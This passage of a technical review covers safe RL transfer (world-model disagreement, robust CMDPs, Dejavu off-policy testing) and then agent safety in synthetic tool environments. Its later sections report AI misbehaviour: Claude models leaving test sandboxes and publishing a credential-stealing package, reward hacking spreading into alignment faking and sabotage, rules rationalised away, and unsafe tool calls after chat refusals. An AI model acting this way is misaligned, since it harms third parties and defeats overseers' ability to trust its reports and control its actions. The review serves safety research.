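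The networks received three images at a time, enough to work out how the block was moving. But when Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, the prediction error changed by only a few percent. Because the training data had a single friction setting and the block moved only when pushed, the current image and action were nearly enough to predict the next state, and using the block's past motion would have improved predictions very little. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied group of networks wouldn't help if they all ignored the same evidence, though they didn't test this. Training with varied friction would probably fix this case, but not failures caused by a change in some other property that was constant in the training data.

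The study covers one simulated task, and its three networks trained for only about 5 percent as many steps as the published model they were based on. But the published model also did not account for the block's motion.

Long imagined rollouts can hide errors in another way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, the model's predictions soon drifted back towards familiar states. Disagreement fell to normal levels while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The models also overestimated reward, which a policy could exploit.

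Language models that stand in for human users can also share errors. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that disagreement between such models was a fairly good guide to which of their comparisons were invalid. But removing the most disputed fifth of the comparisons only reduced the invalid share from 63.7 percent to 54.8 percent.

### Why disagreement sometimes works

The usefulness of disagreement depends first on whether unfamiliar situations are also the dangerous ones. In Seo and colleagues' test without recorded failures, the training data contained no unsafe positions, so avoiding unfamiliar positions also meant avoiding danger. In Wang's arena, every episode had obstacles, and familiar obstacles were no less dangerous than unfamiliar ones.

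What the models can observe also matters. Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden information and sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe states, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything relevant. Berger and colleagues similarly contrast image-based models with models that use direct measurements of a robot's body. Earlier research found that disagreement does increase as errors grow in models that use these direct measurements.

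The methods also measure different things. Disagreement between SPiDR's randomised simulators shows where the result depends on a property, such as friction, that engineers know they are unsure about. Khan and Šiljak's networks all learned from the same friction value, so disagreement between them couldn't show where the result depends on friction. UNISafe has an advantage in long rollouts because its safety value records the worst moment, so a brief rise in disagreement when the predictions enter unfamiliar states still counts, even if they later return to familiar ones.

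Disagreement indicates prediction error most reliably on familiar data. Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and error when predicting one step ahead, but only 0.22 after 15 steps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports 0.68 on data resembling the task and 0.03 on random behaviour.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a much better result for a model that *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined with a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots. The model's disagreement, which serves as its uncertainty estimate, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error over 100 steps. Part of this correlation arises because both grow over time, so the step count alone also predicts error. Disagreement did better than the step count in some comparisons, but not in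 the whole-run test that the researchers had specified in advance.

Wang's finding about the penalty comes from one simulated arena with laser measurements. Wang repeated other parts of the study with different planners, images and a pendulum, but only to test whether more accurate models lead to better plans. Wang also argues, without presenting experiments on language models, that the same principles apply to them and that a model's uncertainty about the next word is a poor substitute for evidence of harm.

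A robot can compare its last prediction with what happened, instead of relying on disagreement. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, this error rose to 2.08 times its normal level while disagreement fell. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses such errors to make a safety filter more cautious when the world model's predictions start to go wrong. But the robot can observe an error only after it acts, which may be too late if its first mistake is serious.

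## Can a policy be shown safe before it acts in the real world?

Before a robot acts in the real world, engineers can train a policy to stay within its budget in every environment in a chosen set, then argue that the real environment belongs to that set. They can also test a finished policy on recordings made in the real environment while an older policy was in control.

### Safe in every environment from a set

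A robust constrained Markov decision process, or robust CMDP, replaces the single simulator with an uncertainty set U of possible environments. The agent looks for the policy π that

maximises min_{p∈U} J(π, p) subject to max_{p∈U} C(π, p) ≤ d.

The minimum is the lowest reward that the policy earns anywhere in the set U, and the maximum is its highest cost there. If the real environment p⋆ is in U, the real cost can't exceed that maximum, so the policy transfers safely. This is stricter than domain randomisation, which limits only the average cost.

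Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, define U by drawing a ball around the simulator. For each state and action, the set includes every prediction of the next state within a chosen distance of the simulator's. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler set, in which the environment follows the simulator with probability 1 − R and can do anything otherwise. For costs, the worst-case future cost after each step is then

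(1 − R) × the future cost expected in the simulator + R × the highest future cost of any state.

In the earlier example, a robot that falls stays down and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5. Suppose its simulated chance of falling at each step is 0.0004 when it walks fast and 0.0001 when it walks slowly. The expected costs are 3.8 and 1.0, so both gaits meet the budget. With R = 0.0002, the worst-case costs rise to 5.6 and 2.9, so the robot can no longer walk fast all the time. If the simulator was accurate, this restriction slows the robot unnecessarily.

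A larger R protects against larger errors but can rule out every policy. At R = 0.001, the slow gait has a worst-case cost of 9.8. Even standing still would exceed the budget, because the set includes environments where a stationary robot falls with probability 0.001 at each step.

If reality lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the engineer chooses R = 0.0002, but on a wet floor the slow gait falls with probability 0.001. Its real cost is about 9, nearly twice the budget, and the calculation would not have revealed this. Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm takes all its samples from the simulator. More samples help it find a better policy for the chosen set, but they can't show whether the set is large enough.

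### Finding a policy for the worst case

A policy often earns its lowest reward in one environment and is least safe in another. For example, a robot may earn the least reward on a sticky floor that slows it down, but be least safe on a slippery floor that makes it fall. Training in an ordinary CMDP can combine reward and cost into one score for one environment. In a robust CMDP, reward and cost can come from different environments, and a change that improves one can worsen the other by the same amount. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) proved in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that training can then get stuck on a poor policy, even with only two environments.

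They also proposed an algorithm that they believed would always find a near-optimal policy, and As and colleagues cited it as having formal guarantees of safety and optimality. An erratum now retracts the main result because of an error in the proof. It adds that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

An engineer can still use a robust guarantee without finding the best policy, because any policy whose worst-case cost is within budget is safe throughout U. But according to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calculating the worst case is often manageable for "rectangular" sets, in which the worst case can vary independently for each state and action, and NP-hard in general for other sets. A rectangular set describes floor friction badly because it includes floors that are slippery only where the robot turns. Preparing for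 such floors makes the robot more cautious than any real floor requires.

Ganguly and Ghosh avoid some of the difficulty by comparing their policy only with policies that meet the limit on every path the worst case could produce. They also found that the best action can depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used, so they add the remaining budget to the state. Their algorithm exceeds the limit by at most ε, but the number of samples it needs grows with the fifth power of the number of steps, which alone contributes a factor of ten billion for a run of 100 steps.

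Real data can reduce the need for a broad worst case. Han and Feng, whose method collects data after deployment to identify its environment, prove a bound of the form

real cost ≤ d + L_c × identification error.

Here L_c limits how quickly the cost can change as the description of the environment changes. If L_c is 20 and the error is 0.1, the cost can exceed the budget by up to 2. The bound tightens as the robot collects data, so it is weakest at first deployment. It also assumes the policy meets its budget in every environment the description can represent, including the real one. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) likewise leaves changes in the distribution of environments to future work.

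### Testing a policy without running it

Testing a policy on real data normally means running it, which is dangerous if the policy is unsafe. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, tests a new policy, called the candidate, on recordings of an incumbent, a policy that is already operating safely in the real environment. The candidate trains in a simulator and doesn't control the real system until it has passed this test.

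The recordings show what happened after the incumbent's actions. To estimate the candidate's cost, Dejavu gives more weight to runs that the candidate would have produced more often. This technique is called importance weighting. The weight of a run up to step t is

ρ₀:ₜ = the product, over steps 0 to t, of (candidate's probability of the action taken) / (incumbent's probability of that action).

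Suppose a delivery robot drives through two aisles and chooses to go fast or slow in each. The incumbent goes fast with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.4. Each fast choice therefore multiplies the weight by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each slow choice by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The cost, recorded at the end, is 10 if the robot went fast twice, 1 if it went fast once, and 0 otherwise. In 100 typical runs by the incumbent:

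| Choices | Runs | Cost per run | Weight | Total weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 4 | 10 | 4 | 160 |
| Fast, slow | 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Slow, fast | 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Slow, slow | 64 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0 |

The incumbent's average cost is 0.72. The weighted average is 208/100 = 2.08, which is exactly what the candidate's average cost would be. This is slightly above the limit of 2, so the candidate is unsafe, although it has never driven the robot.

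The calculation doesn't use a simulator. The real environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the probabilities of its responses cancel out of the weight. If the real brakes are worse than the simulated ones, the recorded costs already reflect that.

But a few runs can dominate the estimate. In this example, four of the 100 runs contribute 77 percent of the weighted cost. There is nearly a one-in-four chance that the incumbent goes fast twice in at most two of the 100 runs. With two such runs and the other costs unchanged, the estimate falls to 1.28, and the unsafe candidate appears to meet the limit easily. An approval test therefore has to account for chance.

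### When to approve a candidate

Dejavu approves a candidate only when an upper confidence bound on its cost, plus an allowance for costs after the recording ends, does not exceed the limit. Tangri and Calliess calculate the bound with a method based on betting.

Divide each run's weighted cost by the highest value it could have, so that the result Y lies between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets before each run that Y will be below m. The run multiplies the gambler's money by

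1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain money. The chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α, however many runs there are.

The candidate passes when the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 dollars for a 5 percent chance of error. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, a run with Y = 0.2 multiplies the money by 1.3, so 12 such runs in a row are enough to pass. A run with Y = 0.7 reduces the money by a fifth.

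Because the limit on errors holds for any number of runs, an engineer can check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checking would raise the chance of approving an unsafe policy.

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), an older method that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, also tests candidate policies on data recorded from a safe policy. Tangri and Calliess explain that HCPI fixes the amount of data in advance and that its guarantee covers one test at a time, so the chance of at least one unsafe deployment grows with the number of tests.

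### Keeping the total risk bounded

A company that keeps improving a robot may test hundreds of candidate policies. If an unsafe policy has a 5 percent chance of passing its test, and the company tests 50 unsafe policies independently, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will pass.

Dejavu divides one lifetime allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest version, test number k gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of it, so the first test gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. With a lifetime allowance of 7.5 percent, the first three tests get 3.75, 1.25 and 0.625 percent. The fractions add up to 1 over an endless sequence, so the chance that any test ever approves an unsafe candidate can't exceed 7.5 percent.

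The shares soon become so small that passing a test takes a lot of data. Dejavu reuses the allowance of any test that approves a candidate. If that candidate was safe, the approval wasn't an error and the allowance is still available. If it was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later errors can't make it fail again. During a long series of approvals, the allowance per test settles near 4.8 percent instead of shrinking to zero.

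If a candidate is rejected, the incumbent stays in place and its recordings can be used to test the next candidate. Dejavu sets the allowances for all these tests before recording begins, so the data can't influence the allowances. An approved candidate becomes the new incumbent, and recording starts again.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with a training simulator that made each one look safer than it was. The "production" environment, which stood in for the real world, was also a simulator. In each task, a step costs 1 if the agent breaks the safety rule:

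| Task | Safety rule | Cost limit | Main differences in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Run no faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping up to 20% lower |
| PointGoal | Stay out of hazards and away from walls | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake | Avoid icy tiles on a grid | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

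They ran each method 20 times per task with different random seeds. The total failure allowance was 10 percent, of which 2.5 percent covered the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. To check the results, they ran every policy that Dejavu deployed for hundreds or thousands of additional production episodes.

Dejavu stayed within its failure allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was also safe but barely improved on the initial policy. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

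SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. Its policies trained without production data, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying about four or five values in production. They left those trials out of its data count. Dejavu needed no such tuning for each task, but it used an average of 9.57 million production steps on HalfCheetahVelocity, 8.65 million on PointGoal and 0.80 million on IcyLake. A robot making 50 decisions per second would take about 53 hours to complete 9.57 million steps.

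Twenty runs per task are too few to confirm a 10 percent limit on failures. Even if none of the 20 runs had deployed an unsafe policy, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The comparison with HCPI is also confounded, because HCPI trained its candidates on production recordings, while Dejavu trained its candidates in a simulator, where experience is plentiful.

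### What a poor simulator costs

An inaccurate simulator can produce unsafe candidate policies, but Dejavu's test has the same small chance of approving an unsafe candidate wherever it came from. The simulator mainly affects how many candidates pass and how much data they need.

The margin between the candidate's real cost and the limit matters most. By the simulation lemma, a larger gap between simulation and reality reduces the margin that a candidate is guaranteed to have. The gambler's winnings grow more slowly when the margin is smaller.

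Tangri and Calliess derive a minimum for the expected number of runs a candidate needs to pass the first test. At their settings for HalfCheetahVelocity, where the cost limit is 5, the minimum is 425 runs of 1,000 steps for a candidate with zero cost, 2,100 for one with a real cost of 4, and about 4,300 for one with a cost of 4.5. A safe candidate close to the limit may therefore fail because the data runs out before it can pass. Dejavu can reject a candidate early if it is unlikely to pass with the remaining data, which avoids wasting recordings.

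If the simulator is so bad that every candidate is unsafe, Dejavu will probably reject one candidate after another while the incumbent stays in control. A robust CMDP with the wrong uncertainty set lacks this protection because its policy goes into use without a test on real data. Engineers can combine the two by training candidates robustly and then testing them with Dejavu. A more cautious candidate may pass with less data because it has a larger safety margin.

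### What the guarantee depends on

Dejavu needs a safe policy from the start. In the HalfCheetahVelocity and PointGoal experiments, Tangri and Calliess checked the initial policy on 256 of its own production runs. A company with a new robot and no trusted controller can't use the method for its first deployment.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a conservative policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. Its method, SOOPER, lets the robot try new behaviour and returns control to the conservative policy when necessary. The paper proves that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning and includes tests on real hardware. Unlike Dejavu, SOOPER lets unproven behaviour run on the real system, so the robot has to recognise in time when to fall back. It uses learned models of the dynamics to do this.

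Recordings of an incumbent policy can be reweighted to evaluate a candidate only if, in each state, the incumbent sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. If the incumbent never turns left at a junction, its recordings contain no evidence about turning left there. Many controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so their recordings can't be reweighted for a candidate that chooses differently.

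Even with overlap, weights can grow enormous over long runs. Multiplying 1,000 ratios of 1.05 gives a number with 22 digits. Dejavu limits this by training candidates to stay close to the incumbent and by capping the weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap. In the delivery example, the cap would reduce the weight of runs with two fast choices from 4 to 2.7 and lower the estimated cost from 2.08 to 1.57. The unsafe candidate would then seem to meet the limit of 2, and recording more runs would not correct the error.

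This assumption did not hold exactly in the experiments. The average weight is always 1 without a cap, but with the cap Tangri and Calliess report averages of 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step on HalfCheetahVelocity, the test could in the worst case underestimate cost by about 20, four times the limit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these tests, so the evidence that the deployed policies were safe comes from the additional production episodes.

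Safety proofs often rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Mestres and colleagues tested their method on humanoid and flying robots, and report that their experiments don't meet some of the assumptions behind their safety guarantees. The robots were still much safer than the guarantees required.

*Physical AI* (2026) lists three uses for real data: training policies, calibrating simulators and validating the results. In Dejavu, engineers can use recordings of the current incumbent only for validation, though they can use recordings of earlier incumbents for training. If they also used the current incumbent's recordings to train or select a candidate, the candidate could pass by fitting chance errors in those recordings, an example of the winner's curse.

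**Stable conditions.** The test assumes that runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states and follow unchanging dynamics. Recordings from a robot with new joints are weak evidence of how a candidate policy will perform after a year of wear. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run continuously without resets and change over time, and leave those cases to future work.

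Dejavu assumes that the recorded costs are correct. If a sensor misses one collision in three, a policy with a real cost of 7.5 will appear to have a cost of 5. Collecting more recordings with the same sensor would make the engineer more confident in the wrong number.

### What zero failures can show

Even with correct labels and stable conditions, real data provides little evidence about events too rare to appear in it. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limits given earlier for robot trials are the values of p that make this chance 5 percent. For large n, the limit is approximately

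p = 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day would average ten failures a day. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the upper limit would be about 1.6 percent.

Published hardware tests are often much smaller. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a simulator-trained drone in 100 flights in a second simulator, then repeated ten of them on a real drone. None of the real flights entered the space around an obstacle. The paper describes this as collision-free transfer, but ten safe trials only put the upper limit on the failure rate at 26 percent. In the second simulator, the worst flight went 97 millimetres into that space, and the paper suggests making obstacles larger during training to allow for such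 errors.

Statistical tests in simulation can use far more trials. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) pairs each controller with a region of conditions in which such tests support its safety. For a drone, the region was 224 times as large as with conventional control methods. In the paper, policies with larger regions also worked better on real hardware. The statistical guarantee applies only to the conditions in the tests, so the failure rate it gives could be wrong for a real drone with different dynamics.

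If the incumbent's recordings contain no crashes, reweighting them gives every candidate a crash cost of zero, including one that would crash often. Dejavu accounts for this by requiring more data when the highest possible cost is larger. On HalfCheetahVelocity, if one step of a crash could add a cost of 1,000 instead of 1 and the limit stayed at 5, a candidate with no recorded cost would need more than 400,000 runs to pass the first test, up from 425.

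A robust CMDP can account for a crash that nobody has recorded, as long as the uncertainty set includes the conditions that cause it. For example, an engineer who knows that floors can be wet can add wet floors to the set before any robot has slipped on one.

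## Does safe behaviour trained in synthetic environments carry over to real software and users?

Language-model agents that practise with simulated tools usually get better at using other tools. It is much less certain that they stay safe, because hardly anyone has trained a safety behaviour on simulated tools and then counted violations on live software. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of transfer. Agents that refuse harmful requests in conversation often act on similar requests once they have tools, and a model that learns to cheat in coding exercises can start to misbehave outside those exercises.

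### How an agent trains on artificial tools

A synthetic environment for a language-model agent has a task, some tools and a way to check the result. The agent reads the task and the tool descriptions, then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. The environment returns a reply, and the agent continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. A checker scores the run, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

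Developers can train a model to imitate a stronger model's successful runs, or let it learn from its own attempts by reinforcement learning. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes a popular reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

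What the agent learns therefore depends on the checker. Suppose one of the two successful attempts also read a customer's private messages. If the checker tests only the final result, both attempts get +1.73.

### One refund in two environments

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) distinguishes three sources of tool replies: real services, language models that make up replies, and programs that update a stored state. Real services give the most authentic replies, but an agent learning from them by trial and error would make its mistakes with real money and files.

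A refund task shows how the other two differ. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to design tools and to simulate their responses when an agent calls them. In one task, a customer returns two items with defective screens. The agent has to check that the return is allowed, restock the items, calculate a refund of $649.48, pay it through Stripe and record it in the accounts, along with a few smaller steps.

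For an executable replica, an engineer would write a small shop program with a database. The refund tool would look up the order, check what the shop had already repaid and add a row to a payments table. If the agent called the tool twice by mistake, the program would either reject the second call or record payments totalling $1,298.96. A checker that reads the database could then penalise the overpayment.

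A model can simulate the refund tool without a table of payments. It reads the tool's description and some notes on the current state, then writes a plausible reply. If the agent requests the same refund again, the model might reply that the refund succeeded again or that the shop had already paid. Castellani and colleagues' published end state for this task lists two items back in stock but no payment, so a checker that used only that end state would give the same score for one refund, two refunds or none. They also compare the agent's tool calls with a known correct sequence, which could expose the extra refund.

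When a model simulates the environment, it can also leave out consequences that nothing prompts it to mention, such as a bank balance falling too low or a confirmation email going to the wrong customer.

Simulated tools usually reply correctly to individual calls. Castellani and colleagues compared 161 simulated replies with those of a conventionally programmed benchmark, and 151 (94 percent) matched. If errors were independent and equally common in ordinary use, only 61 percent of runs with eight calls would be free of them. Many of the mismatches were minor, however, such as differences in whether a tool checks the login or the input first.

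*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in 500 artificial websites. Ordinary clicks follow fixed rules. When an agent submits an order or changes a profile, a language model generates the change to the database, and a program accepts it only if it obeys the site's rules. This check reduced the share of changes that left the database in violation of a rule from 10.7 percent to 2.8 percent.

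Executable replicas are also incomplete, because they contain only what their engineers built. For example, a bank may reverse a real payment weeks later, but an agent can't learn this from a replica that doesn't simulate banks.

### A safety failure for each part of the gap

Liu and colleagues divided the agent sim-to-real gap into observation, action, transition and reward. They were mainly concerned with reliability, but each part of the gap can also make an agent unsafe.

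An agent can misread evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which a security company's scanner installed. Hidden code in the package then stole the company's credentials. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments*, the model first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.

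The mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what the model did. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

An agent may have different tools in deployment than it had in training. Suppose it trains with a single refund tool, but the company that deploys it has two, one that refunds an order and one that refunds everything a customer bought that year. The agent may choose by name and refund far too much, because training with one tool gave it no practice in telling the two apart.

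A real payment can go through even though the reply never arrives. An agent that has learned to retry after an error then pays the customer twice. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents recover from errors by answering their first tool call with a timeout, a refusal of permission or another error. An agent gets full marks if it retries with the correct tool and none if it gives up. This scoring makes sense for measuring reliability, but retrying a payment without checking whether it went through is dangerous, and an agent without permission should often stop and ask someone.

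Suppose the reward in training depends on whether a simulated customer leaves satisfied. The agent can increase its reward by granting refunds that the shop's policy forbids, because the reward doesn't include the shop's losses.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each part of the gap affects accuracy across 21 models. Typing errors and rephrased requests or descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 percent, run-time errors by roughly 30 percent, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by roughly 40 percent. These figures include all wrong tool calls, harmful or harmless.

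### Skills do transfer

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) compared training an agent in a simulated office program with training it in the real one. Their system, Simia, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write the tool replies and judge whether the agent succeeded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks involving one application, then tested it on tasks involving two or three. Before reinforcement learning, the model completed 57.8 percent of the two-application tasks and 27.3 percent of the three-application tasks. Those rates rose to 60.8 and 28.6 percent after training with the real program, and to 64.7 and 34.5 percent after training with o4-mini's simulated replies instead.

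Li and colleagues suggest that agents learned more from the invented version because its error messages were more helpful. In one case, it returned a message that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, while the actual program returned only a fixed failure message. Making an environment less realistic can therefore make it better for training. The drawback for safety is that an agent that has learned to wait for someone to point out its mistakes may not get that help from real software.

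The "real" environment in this comparison was itself a benchmark, with artificial files and calendars. Castellani and colleagues came closer to live services. They trained three small Qwen3 models on recorded runs with tools they had invented, then tested them on several benchmarks, including one they describe as using real, functioning interfaces. Scores on that one rose from 9.8 to 20.5 percent for the smallest model, from 39.3 to 40.9 percent for the middle one and from 43.2 to 53.8 percent for the largest. But they compared these models only with versions that had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from imitating the much larger model that produced the recordings, regardless of which tools it used.

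The work by Zhang and colleagues gives the best evidence that the quality of an environment matters. Language models had generated their 500 websites, and at first only 48.6 percent of the tasks had a solution that a search could find. Some forms had no submit button, and some pages had no link leading to them. Automatic checks and repairs raised the share of solvable tasks to 94.8 percent. The team then trained a small web agent on the sites and tested it on three outside benchmarks, with these success rates:

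| Training | WebArena tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Verified sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Verified sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method gained 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 percentage points over training on unverified sites. With a reward only at the end of each task, the gains were 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points, so rewarding progress produced the rest of the full method's gains. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena is small enough that it could be due to chance.

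The Simia, SynthTools and verified-website studies all measured task success, but none counted how often an agent deleted the wrong record or exceeded its authority. An agent could therefore improve on every benchmark while becoming more dangerous.

Unsolvable tasks could also be a safety problem. If a task has no legitimate solution but its checker has a loophole, only an agent that cheats can succeed. If only one of eight attempts cheated its way to a pass, GRPO would assign it a value of about +2.65, more than either honest success got in the earlier example.

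### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) is the best-known study of how cheating in training affects a model. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. A coding agent can do this by making its program exit with a success signal before any tests run.

MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through synthetic documents or in a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing ones where cheating was possible. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

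The model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing code checks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs, although no part of its training had rewarded sabotage.

The researchers then gave the model conventional safety training, which used human preferences to shape its answers to chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those prompts but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who tested only chat behaviour would have concluded that the training had worked.

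Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour no longer spread much beyond that, perhaps because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to see itself as a rule-breaker. The permission seems to work only if it is part of the training itself, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model beforehand on synthetic documents did not protect it against misalignment from reward hacking.

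These coding environments ran real code, but their reward differed from the developers' aims, so an executable environment with accurate state is not enough to prevent the problem. The study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and selected vulnerable environments. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of cheating by coding models, describes generalisation beyond code as an open question.

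Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied the reverse order, with safety training before cheating. They used synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach a written constitution to some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its rules included "Be Honest" and "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained all the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

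The unit tests in the test tasks contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass them only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The copies with a constitution also learned to cheat, even when training continued to reward them for following it. On short written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", they cheated less than the original model. As in the Anthropic study, the safety training held up better in text than in multi-step coding.

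Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution took longer to learn this but eventually answered nearly as often as the original model. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One model justified helping with an improvised knife by calling it "just a small weapon". A rule gives little protection if the model still states the rule in its reasoning after training but finds an exception to it.

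### Refusals that don't carry over to tools

Much safety training takes place in conversation, where the safe response to a harmful request is to decline. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that decline a request in chat also avoid acting on it when they have tools. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, the model entered "skip_approval" as a required approval number.

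Models with access to tools made unsafe calls for between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The rate had no obvious relation to model size. Adding safety reminders to the instructions reduced it from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B.

The requests in the tool version named the tools to use, so the change in wording may explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues also measured an activity pattern inside the models that is associated with refusal. Unsafe tool calls were more likely when this pattern was weaker. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the models from using tools at all.

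Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found an even sharper contrast in a simulated payment system. Two models followed every rule when they could only write text, but with tools they broke rules in up to 85 percent of cases. Yu ran the agents in one version of the system that blocked forbidden transactions and another that let them through, which separates what an agent tries to do from the harm it causes. Developers need to measure both because a live system may lack the safeguards of the simulated one.

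The effect is smaller in some other tests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) examined models that handle both images and text. Tools raised their rate of failing to refuse harmful requests by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent.

All three studies used artificial tests, so they compare one simulated situation with another. If a model can stop refusing harmful requests once it has tools, a developer has little reason to assume that it will keep refusing when it also has live accounts and requests from strangers.

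### Safety training on simulated tools

An obvious response is to do the safety training with tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, did this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools' replies. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one task, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible. A safe agent would first find out which files matter.

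All 19 open models in an initial test tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut then trained four models on pairs of runs to prefer the safer run in each pair. Each time, Plaut used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing. The test runs were scored by a different model from the one that had labelled the training data. Safety improved greatly, and a second round of training, for helpfulness, removed only 16 percent of the gain.

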